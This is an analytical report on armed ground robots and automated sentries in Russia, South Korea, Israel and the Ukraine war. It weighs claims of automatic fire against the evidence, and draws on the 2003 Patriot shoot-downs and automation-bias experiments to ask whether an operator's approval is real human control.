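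In June 2026 the Russian war correspondent Alexander Rogatkin published a video of the Dym-2, a turret that sits in a concrete well when inactive. www1.ru's *80-barrel machine gun complex for RSF positions protection* (2026) describes a remotely controlled installation with 80 barrels and a range of 150 m that covers a sector of up to 240 degrees. The 2016 sentry could fire in a full circle to 400 m, so the two are probably different models. Dym-2 turrets protect missile launch silos, according to Lenta.ru's *Журналист рассказал о «свинцовом облаке» для защиты ядерных ракет* (2026) ("Journalist describes 'lead cloud' protecting nuclear missiles").

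Захарова, *Свинцовое облако* (Zakharova, "Lead Cloud") reports that Rogatkin also claimed the turrets can work either under an operator's control or automatically. The Russian wording is available, but its verb, *funktsionirovat'*, only means "to function", so it could refer to searching for targets or to firing at them. Rogatkin described a drone shot full of holes, so he may have meant automatic fire at drones. The evidence supports the conclusion that the weapon has been fielded under remote control, but no one has confirmed its automatic mode.

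One operator can control up to 16 Dym-2 turrets, according to www1.ru. The War Zone noted in 2016 that someone monitoring several sentries could actively control only one at a time. During an attack from several directions, the other turrets would have to wait unless they could fire without an operator. That gives the missile forces a reason to want an automatic mode, but it does not show that they have one. The turrets also record events and the operator's actions, so anyone with access to the logs could tell whether a particular shot had been approved.

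### Platform-M

Platform-M is a tracked robot that weighs about 800 kg and carries a 7.62 mm machine gun and four grenade launchers. The maker's claim about automatic and semi-automatic control is as ambiguous here as for the silo guards. The Diplomat reported that footage published by the Russian state broadcaster RT in 2015 showed a remotely controlled version.

Later evidence also points to remote control. *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reports that Russia tested Platform-M in its large Zapad-2017 exercise and was considering it for guarding borders and bases. In March 2018 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, indicated that the armed forces were already using remotely operated combat systems. Bendett, an American specialist in Russian military robotics, concluded that real autonomy on the battlefield was "proving elusive".

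Thomas recounts that Russian analysts discussing weapons for robots like Platform-M wrote in 2019 that only a human using remote control was trusted to open fire. They described deciding when to fire as an unsolved problem. This is good evidence because the analysts wrote for a Russian military journal and had little reason to understate what the machines could do.

The evidence for combat use is much weaker. Russian state media reported that Platform-M and another armed robot, Argo, had helped to kill up to 70 rebels in Syria. According to a separate survey by Bendett, the investigative group Bellingcat examined the story and found that armed ground robots had probably not fought there. The survey, which dates from about 2017, also lists Platform-M as in service with Russia's Pacific Fleet, but it does not establish that the fleet still uses the robot.

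### Uran-9

The Uran-9 is much heavier, at about ten tonnes, and the evidence of how it performed is better. Army Technology's *Uran-9* lists a manual mode, in which one operator controls the vehicle from up to 3 km away, and an autonomous mode. In autonomous mode, the vehicle follows a path set by the operator, avoids obstacles, and can automatically identify, detect, track and "defend" enemy targets.

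"Defend" makes no sense there. It may be a mistranslation of "defeat" or "defend against", either of which would be a claim about firing. The other functions are clear enough, but they describe only a vehicle that drives itself and points out targets, so whether an automatic firing mode was advertised depends on a guess about what "defend" means.

Russia tried the Uran-9 in Syria, and in 2018 a researcher from the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute reported the results. Among low buildings, operators could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 m away, at best a sixth of the advertised distance. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The sensors could identify targets at no more than about 2 km, although the advertised detection range was 6 km by day. The 30 mm gun fired late six times and once failed to fire, and the robot could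 not fire accurately while moving.

An industry source disputed this, saying the Uran-9 had performed well in Syria, but added that engineers were working to improve its range, response time and data bandwidth. That work suggests the communication problems were real. The institute's account is more convincing because it includes counts and distances, and because a ministry institute had little to gain by making a Russian weapon look bad.

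The trial results are about remote operation and do not measure how well the robot selected targets by itself. They show that the robot depended heavily on its radio link. If an autonomous combat mode was working at the time, lost connections evidently still mattered. The evidence best supports describing the robot as remotely controlled, with automated aids for finding and tracking targets.

The Uran-9 formally entered Russian service in January 2019 and took part in exercises in 2021. At the 2022 Victory Day parade, trucks carried the vehicles, which were missing their sensors. The Uran-9 counts as a fielded vehicle, but none of this confirms its autonomous mode or shows how many were still in use in 2025 and 2026.

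### South Korea's SGR-A1

The SGR-A1 is a stationary sentry rather than a ground vehicle, but the dispute about it concerns the same kind of switch that the invented patrol robot has. Samsung Techwin unveiled it in 2006 for use near the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It combined cameras, a machine gun and a voice system that could challenge an intruder for a password.

The dispute began in 2007, when a Samsung Techwin engineer, Myung Ho Yoo, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a human should make the final decision to shoot. But the magazine also reported that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. In 2010 a company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, denied this, telling the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the robots could watch automatically but could not fire automatically at anyone they detected.

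Both accounts could be accurate if the company had removed or locked the mode in the version it supplied to the army. "Could not" may also have meant "were not allowed to", which would be a rule for soldiers rather than a limit of the machine. Inspecting the settings on a deployed unit would resolve this, as would a trial in which the operator did nothing. The company's denial deserves some weight because it is specific to firing, but the company had a strong interest in making it.

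South Korea tested Samsung's SGR-A1 sentry robot at a guard post in 2010. The evidence suggests that an operator decides when it fires, but whether it can also fire automatically is disputed. Hanwha, another South Korean group, took over Samsung's defence business in 2015. The 2010 trial does not show whether any SGR-A1 still guards the border in 2026, or how it is configured.

### Guardium and Jaguar

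Claims about how Israel's two border vehicles drive can easily be mistaken for claims about how they shoot. The Guardium was a small patrol vehicle that the Israeli army used along the Gaza border from about 2008. Andersson's survey mentions reactions during its programmed patrols, which could mean stopping, sounding an alarm or firing. The evidence supports automated patrolling with remote supervision, but not automatic fire. From 2016 the army began replacing the Guardium with unmanned vehicles based on a Ford pickup truck, so the Guardium is now mainly of historical interest.

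The Jaguar, developed by Israel Aerospace Industries with the army, is newer and carries a 7.62 mm machine gun. When the army presented it in 2021, news reports called it "semi-autonomous". It could drive to a chosen place, avoid obstacles and return to recharge itself. According to the army, a remote operator controlled the gun, so "semi-autonomous" described the driving.

The 2021 announcements show that the army intended to use the Jaguar on the Gaza border. They are poor evidence of what the robot does now, because Hamas broke through that border in October 2023 and the war that followed changed how the army guards it.

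### Claims and evidence compared

The modes in this table concern selecting targets and firing. An unconfirmed standing means the evidence above does not show whether the machine is in use.

| Machine | Claim | Best evidence | Supported mode | Standing in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian mobile silo guard | "Automatic weapons system" (2014); hits targets in "automatic and semi-automatic mode" (2016) | Spokesman's quoted term "remote-controlled firing system"; plans to train operators | Remote control | Unconfirmed |
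| Russian stationary sentry of 2016 | Fires in "automatic and semi-automatic mode" | Reports of an operator who controls the turret; designer's account of visual identification | Remote control, with automated detection | Turrets at Kozelsk by 2018, but model unconfirmed |
| Dym-2 | Works under an operator or "automatically" | Russian descriptions of a remotely controlled turret that logs the operator's actions | Remote control; automatic fire unconfirmed | Guarding silos in June 2026, by Russian accounts |
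| Platform-M | Destroys targets under "automatic or semiautomatic" control | Russian analysts' 2019 statement that only a human decides to open fire | Remote control | Unconfirmed; in Pacific Fleet service around 2017 |
| Uran-9 | Autonomous mode that finds, tracks and "defends" targets | Defence ministry institute's results from Syria | Remote control, with automated aids | Entered service in 2019; current use unconfirmed |
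| SGR-A1 | Automatic mode in which it decides to shoot | Company's 2010 denial that it can fire automatically | Operator decides; automatic fire disputed | Unconfirmed; on trial in 2010 |
| Guardium | Patrols and reacts by itself | Descriptions of programmed patrols | Automatic fire not supported | Army began replacing it in 2016 |
| Jaguar | "Semi-autonomous" | Army's 2021 account of self-driving and a remotely operated gun | Remote control | Unconfirmed; announced for the Gaza border in 2021 |

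## What operators and machines do in Ukraine's armed ground robots

As of late 2026, operators remotely control most ground robots in the war in Ukraine, including the armed robots whose missions are best documented. Software has begun to take over driving and to point out possible targets, but no unit or maker described below claims that its robot chooses and shoots people by itself. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian forces and manufacturers, who want to publicise successes and have reason to stress human control because automatic fire is controversial.

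### How many missions are armed

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures cited in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that the ministry counted 31,769 in November, bringing the total since January to 203,019. Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management system, and specialists from Brave1, a defence innovation cluster, check the results. Successful missions earn units points that they can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to overstate their results.

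It is unclear whether these totals include any combat. UNITED24 Media describes them as logistics and evacuation missions, whereas Farrell treats the same January figure as part of a broader count and lists strikes, reconnaissance and minelaying among the robots' jobs. Either way, most missions are supply runs. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) gives a rare breakdown for the 3rd Assault Brigade, where about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2% are combat. If that share held across the army, robots would carry out about 600 to 700 combat missions a month. The true number may well be lower, because this brigade has specialised in armed robots more than most.

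The clearest count of armed missions comes from NC13, a strike unit that grew out of the same brigade. In nine months it carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations with robots, plus 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines, according to Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. These numbers exclude deliveries, because a separate unit handles the brigade's supplies and evacuations. NC13 also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explained that this is the number of people robots replaced on strike missions. For example, two robots carrying explosives might replace up to eight soldiers in destroying a dugout.

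Bidochko reports that the number of military units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. According to the think tank CEPA, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy set a target of at least 50,000 new vehicles for the year. Neither figure separates armed robots from unarmed ones, and the same model can be either. Soldiers use one called TerMIT to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded, but it can also carry a combat module. Production figures also overstate the number in service because many robots are lost. Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day.

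### Holding a crossroads for 45 days

The most detailed account of an armed mission is of a Droid TW 12.7, a robot with a heavy machine gun that held a position for 45 days in 2025. NC13 used it in place of an infantry team at a contested crossroads. The robot moved up to the crossroads each day and withdrew to a covered location each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. It also changed position at the request of the command and observation post.

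Aerial drones watched the area continuously and sent back information about Russian movements. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired the machine gun from about 10 km away, as army officials explain in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). It is unclear whether the operator, a drone pilot or an officer at the command post confirmed the threat. In each case, a person selected the target and a person fired, so the robot was under remote control.

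A crew about 4 km from the line of contact serviced the robot every two days, according to Charter97 (2026), which relays an interview Zinkevych gave to Business Insider. Servicing took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. The operator's link is less well documented. Many early ground robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, so a distance of 10 km suggests a satellite connection, a relay or an improved radio.

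Any automation was probably limited to driving. *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, says the robot navigated terrain autonomously. It also says the AI system "directly engaged enemy forces", which contradicts the officials' account that an operator fired. The officials are much better placed to know, and the entry is labelled as AI-generated.

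What the robot achieved remains unverified. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reports that Zinkevych described the mission in an interview with DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. The brigade and its parent corps announced the mission in December 2025. These accounts all come from the same side, and largely from the same officer, so they amount to one claim. Sources also disagree on the mission's date, which Washington Technology gives as summer 2025 and the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* gives as late 2025.

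The claim that one robot "held" the crossroads also needs qualifying, because the robot left every evening and the aerial drones provided the surveillance. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, doubts that ground robots can hold territory. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, he compares using them for this purpose to sending tanks without infantry.

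### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

On 9 July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots. The brigade released a video but did not give the date of the operation (Fratsyvir, 2025, *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops*).

The ground robots in this attack carried anti-tank mines instead of guns. They and small aerial attack drones struck Russian fortifications that had withstood two earlier assaults by neighbouring units. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians saw the message through a drone. Aerial drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Infantry entered the position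 only after the surrender.

Nothing in the brigade's account suggests that any of this was automated. Someone saw the message through a camera and someone held back the next explosion, so the soldiers surrendered to people operating machines. Human control mattered here because the law protects those who surrender, and software that recognises only human shapes could not have understood the message on the cardboard. It is unclear from the brigade's account who decided to hold back, how quickly they decided, or how many Russians had already died.

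In April 2026 Zelenskyy said that unmanned systems alone had captured a position and taken a Russian surrender for the first time in the war. He did not identify the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he meant an assault north of Kharkiv by another brigade, Khartiia, but a spokesperson for that brigade had mentioned finding corpses, not taking prisoners. The 2025 surrender fits Zelenskyy's description better, so his speech is poor evidence of a second surrender.

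Wall Street Journal reporters who watched footage of the Khartiia assault described a land drone that "fired back" at the Russian line with its machine gun. Taken literally, the phrase means that the robot operated the gun itself, but no one can confirm that from the footage.

### Attacks with machine-gun robots

In July 2026 Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment attacked a Russian position with ground robots. According to the regiment's account in razomua.media, a Droid TW 12.7 opened fire from up to a kilometre away, and aerial drones then finished the attack. The regiment reported killing five soldiers. This was probably the attack near Dobropillya that Noone describes, since the number of dead and the mix of machines match.

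According to Noone, drone operators carried out that attack. Tollast credits the satellite internet service Starlink with making such operations possible. There is no sign that software selected the targets. The account of the casualties and the sequence of events relies on the regiment's own data and on video it compiled from its drones.

Less is known about the attack by 28 armed robots that Axe covers. It took place near Lyman, and some of the robots carried automatic grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons or explosives. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes these details to Russian sources, which had a reason to exaggerate the attack's size because Russian drones stopped it. The details also don't establish how many people controlled the robots.

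### What makers and units say they have automated

Automation has progressed furthest in driving. Within four days in late 2026, news outlets reported "world first" claims by two Ukrainian groups, each for a ground robot that navigates by itself. Both claims concern driving, although the headlines use broader terms such as "AI-controlled" and "autonomous battlefield mission".

In late August, AI KIT, a navigation module from TerMIT's manufacturer, Tencore, was used in a 17-hour combat mission with the Achilles Brigade, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Off-road, the software looks for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles and assesses whether the robot can get through. Tencore is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, so the August robots presumably depended on at least one of these.

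A regiment of the Khartiia Corps made the other claim, that its robot drove nearly 20 km without human intervention. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser sensor and built a three-dimensional model of it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*, so people had done much of their work in advance. The regiment also said that automatic driving leaves operators free to look out for mines and Russian drones, which suggests that they still supervise.

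Software also helps find targets. Safronov (2026), in *DevDroid Starts Mass Production of Shumer UGV with Two-Rifle Turret*, reports that DevDroid's Shumer, a cheap robot that carries two assault rifles, detects people at up to 300 m, alerts the operator and tracks the target. None of these functions is automatic fire, and the alert implies that the operator still has a decision to make.

Aiming is harder to assess. The robot that Ukraine landed on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July 2026 had a machine gun with what Bidochko calls an "AI-assisted targeting system". That could mean highlighting people on a screen, keeping the gun on a target or something more. She also describes the weapon module as remotely operated, so a person probably made the decision to fire. The soldiers who carried out the raid say an uncrewed boat delivered the robot. The outcome is unclear, according to Noone.

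A robot's functions can also change after it leaves the factory. Ukrainian companies sell small modules with software for navigation and target recognition, some of which fit gun turrets on ground vehicles, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Two Droids from the same production line could therefore have different control modes.

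The table applies the stages used for the Russian guard robots to each function.

| Function | Furthest stage reported by late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along a scanned route | Used on a combat mission | Scan the route and watch for threats |
| Driving without an operator, link or GPS | In development | Drive or supervise |
| Detecting and tracking people | In mass production | Judge the target and, it appears, decide whether to fire |
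| Aiming | Used in combat, but the software's exact role is unclear | Operate the gun remotely |
| Continuing or returning after losing the link | A development priority; regular use unconfirmed | Restore the link or recover the vehicle |
| Selecting people and firing without approval | Not claimed for any robot described here | Make the decision |

Independent assessments are consistent with this account. RAND's April 2026 analysis, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, describes ground robots as mostly remotely operated, with autonomy only for specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. The head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous, though that estimate is not limited to ground robots.

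The invented patrol robot would be similar to these machines when its switch is set to "operator approves". Its 400 m detection range is only somewhat longer than the one DevDroid advertises. None of the Ukrainian robots described here has a confirmed equivalent of the other switch position.

### What jamming does to the case for automation

Supply and evacuation routes now stretch 15 to 20 km through ground that Russian drones can reach. Robots typically travel at no more than 15 km/h, so an operator may need an uninterrupted link for hours, but every available link has a weakness. Jamming or terrain can block radio. Jamming does not affect fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits the robot's range and an explosion can cut it.

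Starlink has given Ukraine an advantage, particularly since February 2026, when the service blocked Russian military use of its terminals. But Russia has since fielded jammers that target Starlink's frequencies. Bidochko notes that even without interference, the uplink often cannot carry continuous video from a combat robot. An operator who sees a broken or delayed picture may be unable to tell whom they are about to shoot.

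Tollast suggests that full autonomy could solve the problem of lost links and expects Ukraine to achieve it at scale eventually. The argument is strong for driving, because a robot that loses its link can end up stuck in a crater or exposed on a road, whereas one that drives itself might still deliver its load or return. The obstacles are mainly practical. Even good machine vision fails on churned-up ground, and according to RAND's analysis, powerful onboard computers make a cheap vehicle expensive. Moving the computing off the vehicle would make the robot depend on a link again.

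Jamming also gives armies a reason to want automatic fire. If a robot guarding a crossroads can fire only on command, an attacker who jams it can walk past. Automatic fire would let the robot keep shooting, but the operator could neither see the target nor stop the gun. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because civilians, including children and elderly people, still live in areas where the army operates. An army official likewise said that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. These statements describe a policy, which Ukraine could change if losses or jamming got worse.

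Better communication links would reduce the pressure to automate without removing the operator. Units already alternate between radio, Starlink, cable and aerial relays, and researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics Institute list automatic switching between channels as a priority. A shortage of operators could still lead armies to automate. Each additional drone generally requires another operator, so large fleets will need software that lets one person supervise several machines, which would leave that person less time to examine each target.

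### Russia's ground robots

Russia also uses ground robots on a large scale, but there is much less evidence of who controls them. In April 2026 StateWatch, a think tank in Kyiv, identified 32 Russian models and confirmed that at least 20 had been in combat, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. The models that had been in combat were not necessarily armed, since most ground robots on both sides resemble tracked trolleys for supplies and the wounded.

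Ukraine's figures for Russian losses do not show how many ground robots Russia has. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 that year, but its General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November. The larger number may include robots that were damaged and repaired, or hit more than once. Neither figure separates armed robots from supply vehicles.

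The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Russian developers are working on more offensive machines, including ground robots that carry and launch small attack drones. It also mentions a combat platform called Cultivator and a swarm concept called Roy. A swarm would need a good deal of automatic coordination, but the vehicles could coordinate their movements while people still chose the targets.

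Losing Starlink gives Russia a strong reason to automate driving, as does its earlier experience in Syria, where operators repeatedly lost contact with the Uran-9. For now, the Russian robots at the front are most likely remotely controlled, since remote control is common among ground robots, but the evidence does not confirm this for each model.

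## Whether an operator's approval amounts to control

Under semi-automatic control, an operator has to approve each target but can approve one without judging it. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". It argues that attention fades and skills decay until only the appearance of oversight is left.

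One test of whether an approval is a real decision or a formality is whether the operator would have answered differently for a different target. If an operator approves 95% of alerts about enemy soldiers and 95% of alerts about farmers, requiring approval does almost nothing to protect the farmers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the missing quality "tracking", meaning that the system's behaviour responds to a person's reasons. It pairs this with "tracing", meaning that the behaviour can be traced to someone who understood it and could influence it.

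### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode and an "automatic" mode, which is supervised automatic control because an operator can still stop a launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and warned about the risks in a 1992 paper.

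During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. FlightGlobal (2004) dates the shootdown to 22 March, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* dates it to 23 March. On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

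In the F/A-18 case, an officer gave an order that unintentionally caused a launch. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's response ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires by itself. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

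This officer had the authority to hold fire, and the order reached the batteries. But he did not have an accurate idea of what the machine would do next, because he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what that mode meant. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

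The operators' part in the Tornado's loss is less clear. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a misidentified track. Hawley writes that the F/A-18 launch happened in automatic mode, so this probably refers to the Tornado. If so, an operator gave the approval that semi-automatic mode requires, and it did not prevent the mistake.

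The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found several causes, including poor identification equipment, weak communication links and operators trained to trust the software. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, however, the batteries faced nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. They engaged all nine missiles, probably successfully each time, so Patriot did its intended job well. But the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of its engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

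A robot on a quiet border would face a similar imbalance. Suppose 1,000 people pass it in a month and two of them are attackers. Software that catches both attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would raise about 12 alerts, ten of them false. An operator who approved every alert would shoot mostly civilians, even though the software classified about 99% of the people correctly.

Distrusting the machine does not solve the problem. The US Navy's comparable AEGIS system relies much more on its crews' judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one.

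### What an operator needs

An operator needs five things for an approval to be a real decision. Evaluators can check all five before an army deploys the robot, and can recheck several from its logs.

| What the operator needs | How to check it | Sign of a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | Show operators soldiers, civilians with tools and people surrendering, at the robot's real range and picture quality; save the image behind each approval | Operators cannot reliably tell these people apart |
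| Time | Log when each alert, picture and decision occurs, on busy nights as well as quiet ones | Approvals come faster than a careful review took in trials |
| Understanding of the machine | Have operators predict what the robot will do after each command, then give the command | The robot's response surprises them |
| Power to refuse | Plant false alerts in exercises and count refusals; read the orders and procedures | Refusing needs a superior's permission, but approving does not |
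| A working link | Delay, degrade and cut the signal during trials; log the delay on every command | The picture is out of date, or a refusal arrives after the shot |

A log of 200 consecutive approvals may mean that the software is very accurate or that the operator has stopped checking the targets. Planting twenty false alerts in an exercise would help to show whether the operator is still checking, provided that the operator does not know when to expect them.

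The time an operator needs includes time to work out what is going on. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of remotely supervised ships, cites survey evidence that this can take minutes, including the walk to the controls. A soldier already at a screen should be quicker, though perhaps not after hours without an alert. After the Patriot shoot-downs, a US general asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

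Military testers do try to measure understanding, though it is harder to measure than delay. A decade after the shoot-downs, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still found that Patriot training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying such systems before the military awards a contract, partly to establish where they are most likely to fail. That would also help operators, because someone who knows that the patrol robot confuses shovels with rifles knows what to check for.

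An operator's power to refuse approval depends on the organisation as well as the equipment. A refuse button is of little use to a soldier whose commander treats every refusal as a failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

Delay in the communications link can weaken an operator's control even when the connection holds. If the picture and the command are each delayed by a second, tracking software can keep the gun on a moving person, but the gun could fire before the operator sees that the person has just dropped a weapon.

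### One operator and four robots

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks whether a weapon is under human control if its user has very little time to veto an attack. Suppose one operator supervises four of the hypothetical patrol robots and all four raise an alert at the same moment. If the operator can review only one alert at a time and each review takes 20 seconds, the last alert waits 60 seconds before its review begins.

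Suppose that, under supervised automatic control, each robot fires 30 seconds after its alert unless the operator vetoes the shot. The operator finishes the first review at 20 seconds and is halfway through the second at 30 seconds, when the other three robots fire. The operator has a formal veto over all four shots but has time to review only one.

Under semi-automatic control, no robot fires without a review, but waiting for reviews causes delay. The operator decides on the four alerts after 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds. In 80 seconds, a person running at 5 m/s covers 400 m, the robot's whole detection range, so an attacker could reach the last robot just as the operator decides on its alert.

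Changing only the review time gives quite different results:

| Time per review | Unreviewed shots under supervised automatic control | Wait for the last decision under semi-automatic control | Distance a runner covers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 3 | 80 s | 400 m |
| 12 s | 2 | 48 s | 240 m |
| 7 s | 0 | 28 s | 140 m |

At 7 seconds per review, the operator can finish checking every alert in time in either mode, but 7 seconds may not be enough to tell a soldier from a farmer.

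An emergency button that stopped all four robots at once would also prevent the unreviewed shots. The operator could press it as soon as the alerts came in and then review the alerts one by one. The robots couldn't fire until the operator approved, so pressing the button would in effect switch them to semi-automatic control.

One person can supervise four robots when the work is less demanding. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute competition run in which one supervisor oversaw four unarmed robots. Apart from launching them, the supervisor took direct control only five times. The robots were searching for objects, so the supervisor could review old pictures in the last five minutes to look for any they had missed, but an operator cannot take back a mistaken shot.

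*GURU* (2026) argues that people supervising teams of drones should set goals, handle exceptions and give authorisations while the drones fly themselves. It cites US military trials in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. For ground vehicles, this approach reduces the work of driving, but each authorisation still takes a person's time.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the machine did not alert them. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

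Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

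People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background in AI therefore seems to make people more deferential. People who were better at the task changed their answers less often, 18% of the time if they got every practice round right and over 25% if they got none right. Changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these figures measure deference more than error.

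Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

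Both groups rejected correct advice in about 44–45% of trials. This figure may overstate their aversion to algorithms because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

The study is only weak evidence that training helps. Cadets also did better than the public in the practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52%, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. They did not test whether cadets would miss a threat that the software failed to flag.

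Participants in a third study deferred much more. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then gave a random answer, and participants could change their own before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

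In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people, they did so in 67.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

A likely explanation for this result is that participants could not check the advice. The image no longer showed the answer, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Haste cannot explain the result, because the answers had no time limit. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was still visible and participants accepted wrong advice much less often. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that an operator with plenty of time and a blurred picture may still defer to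 the robot.

None of these experiments reproduces the job of supervising an armed robot. The participants were not in danger, and most were civilians. The Patriot crews are closer to the real case, but two shoot-downs are too few to estimate how often operators would make the same mistake.

### Can approval under time pressure be effective?

Hawley makes a more informed case that approval is nominal. In his experience, the military considered its requirement for "positive human control" met even with little more than a "warm body" at the controls. He thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that an inadequately trained crew leaves the system fully automated in practice. But he doesn't oppose automation, and he accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm crews who tried to control every launch.

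His remedy is to teach crews when the machine is likely to be wrong, train them on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and let designers revise the system as they learn how people use it. The cadets' results are consistent with this, since the cadets responded more to how well the adviser had been tested than to whether it was an AI. A patrol robot's operators could practise on the scenes its software most often gets wrong. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests when events did not go as planned.

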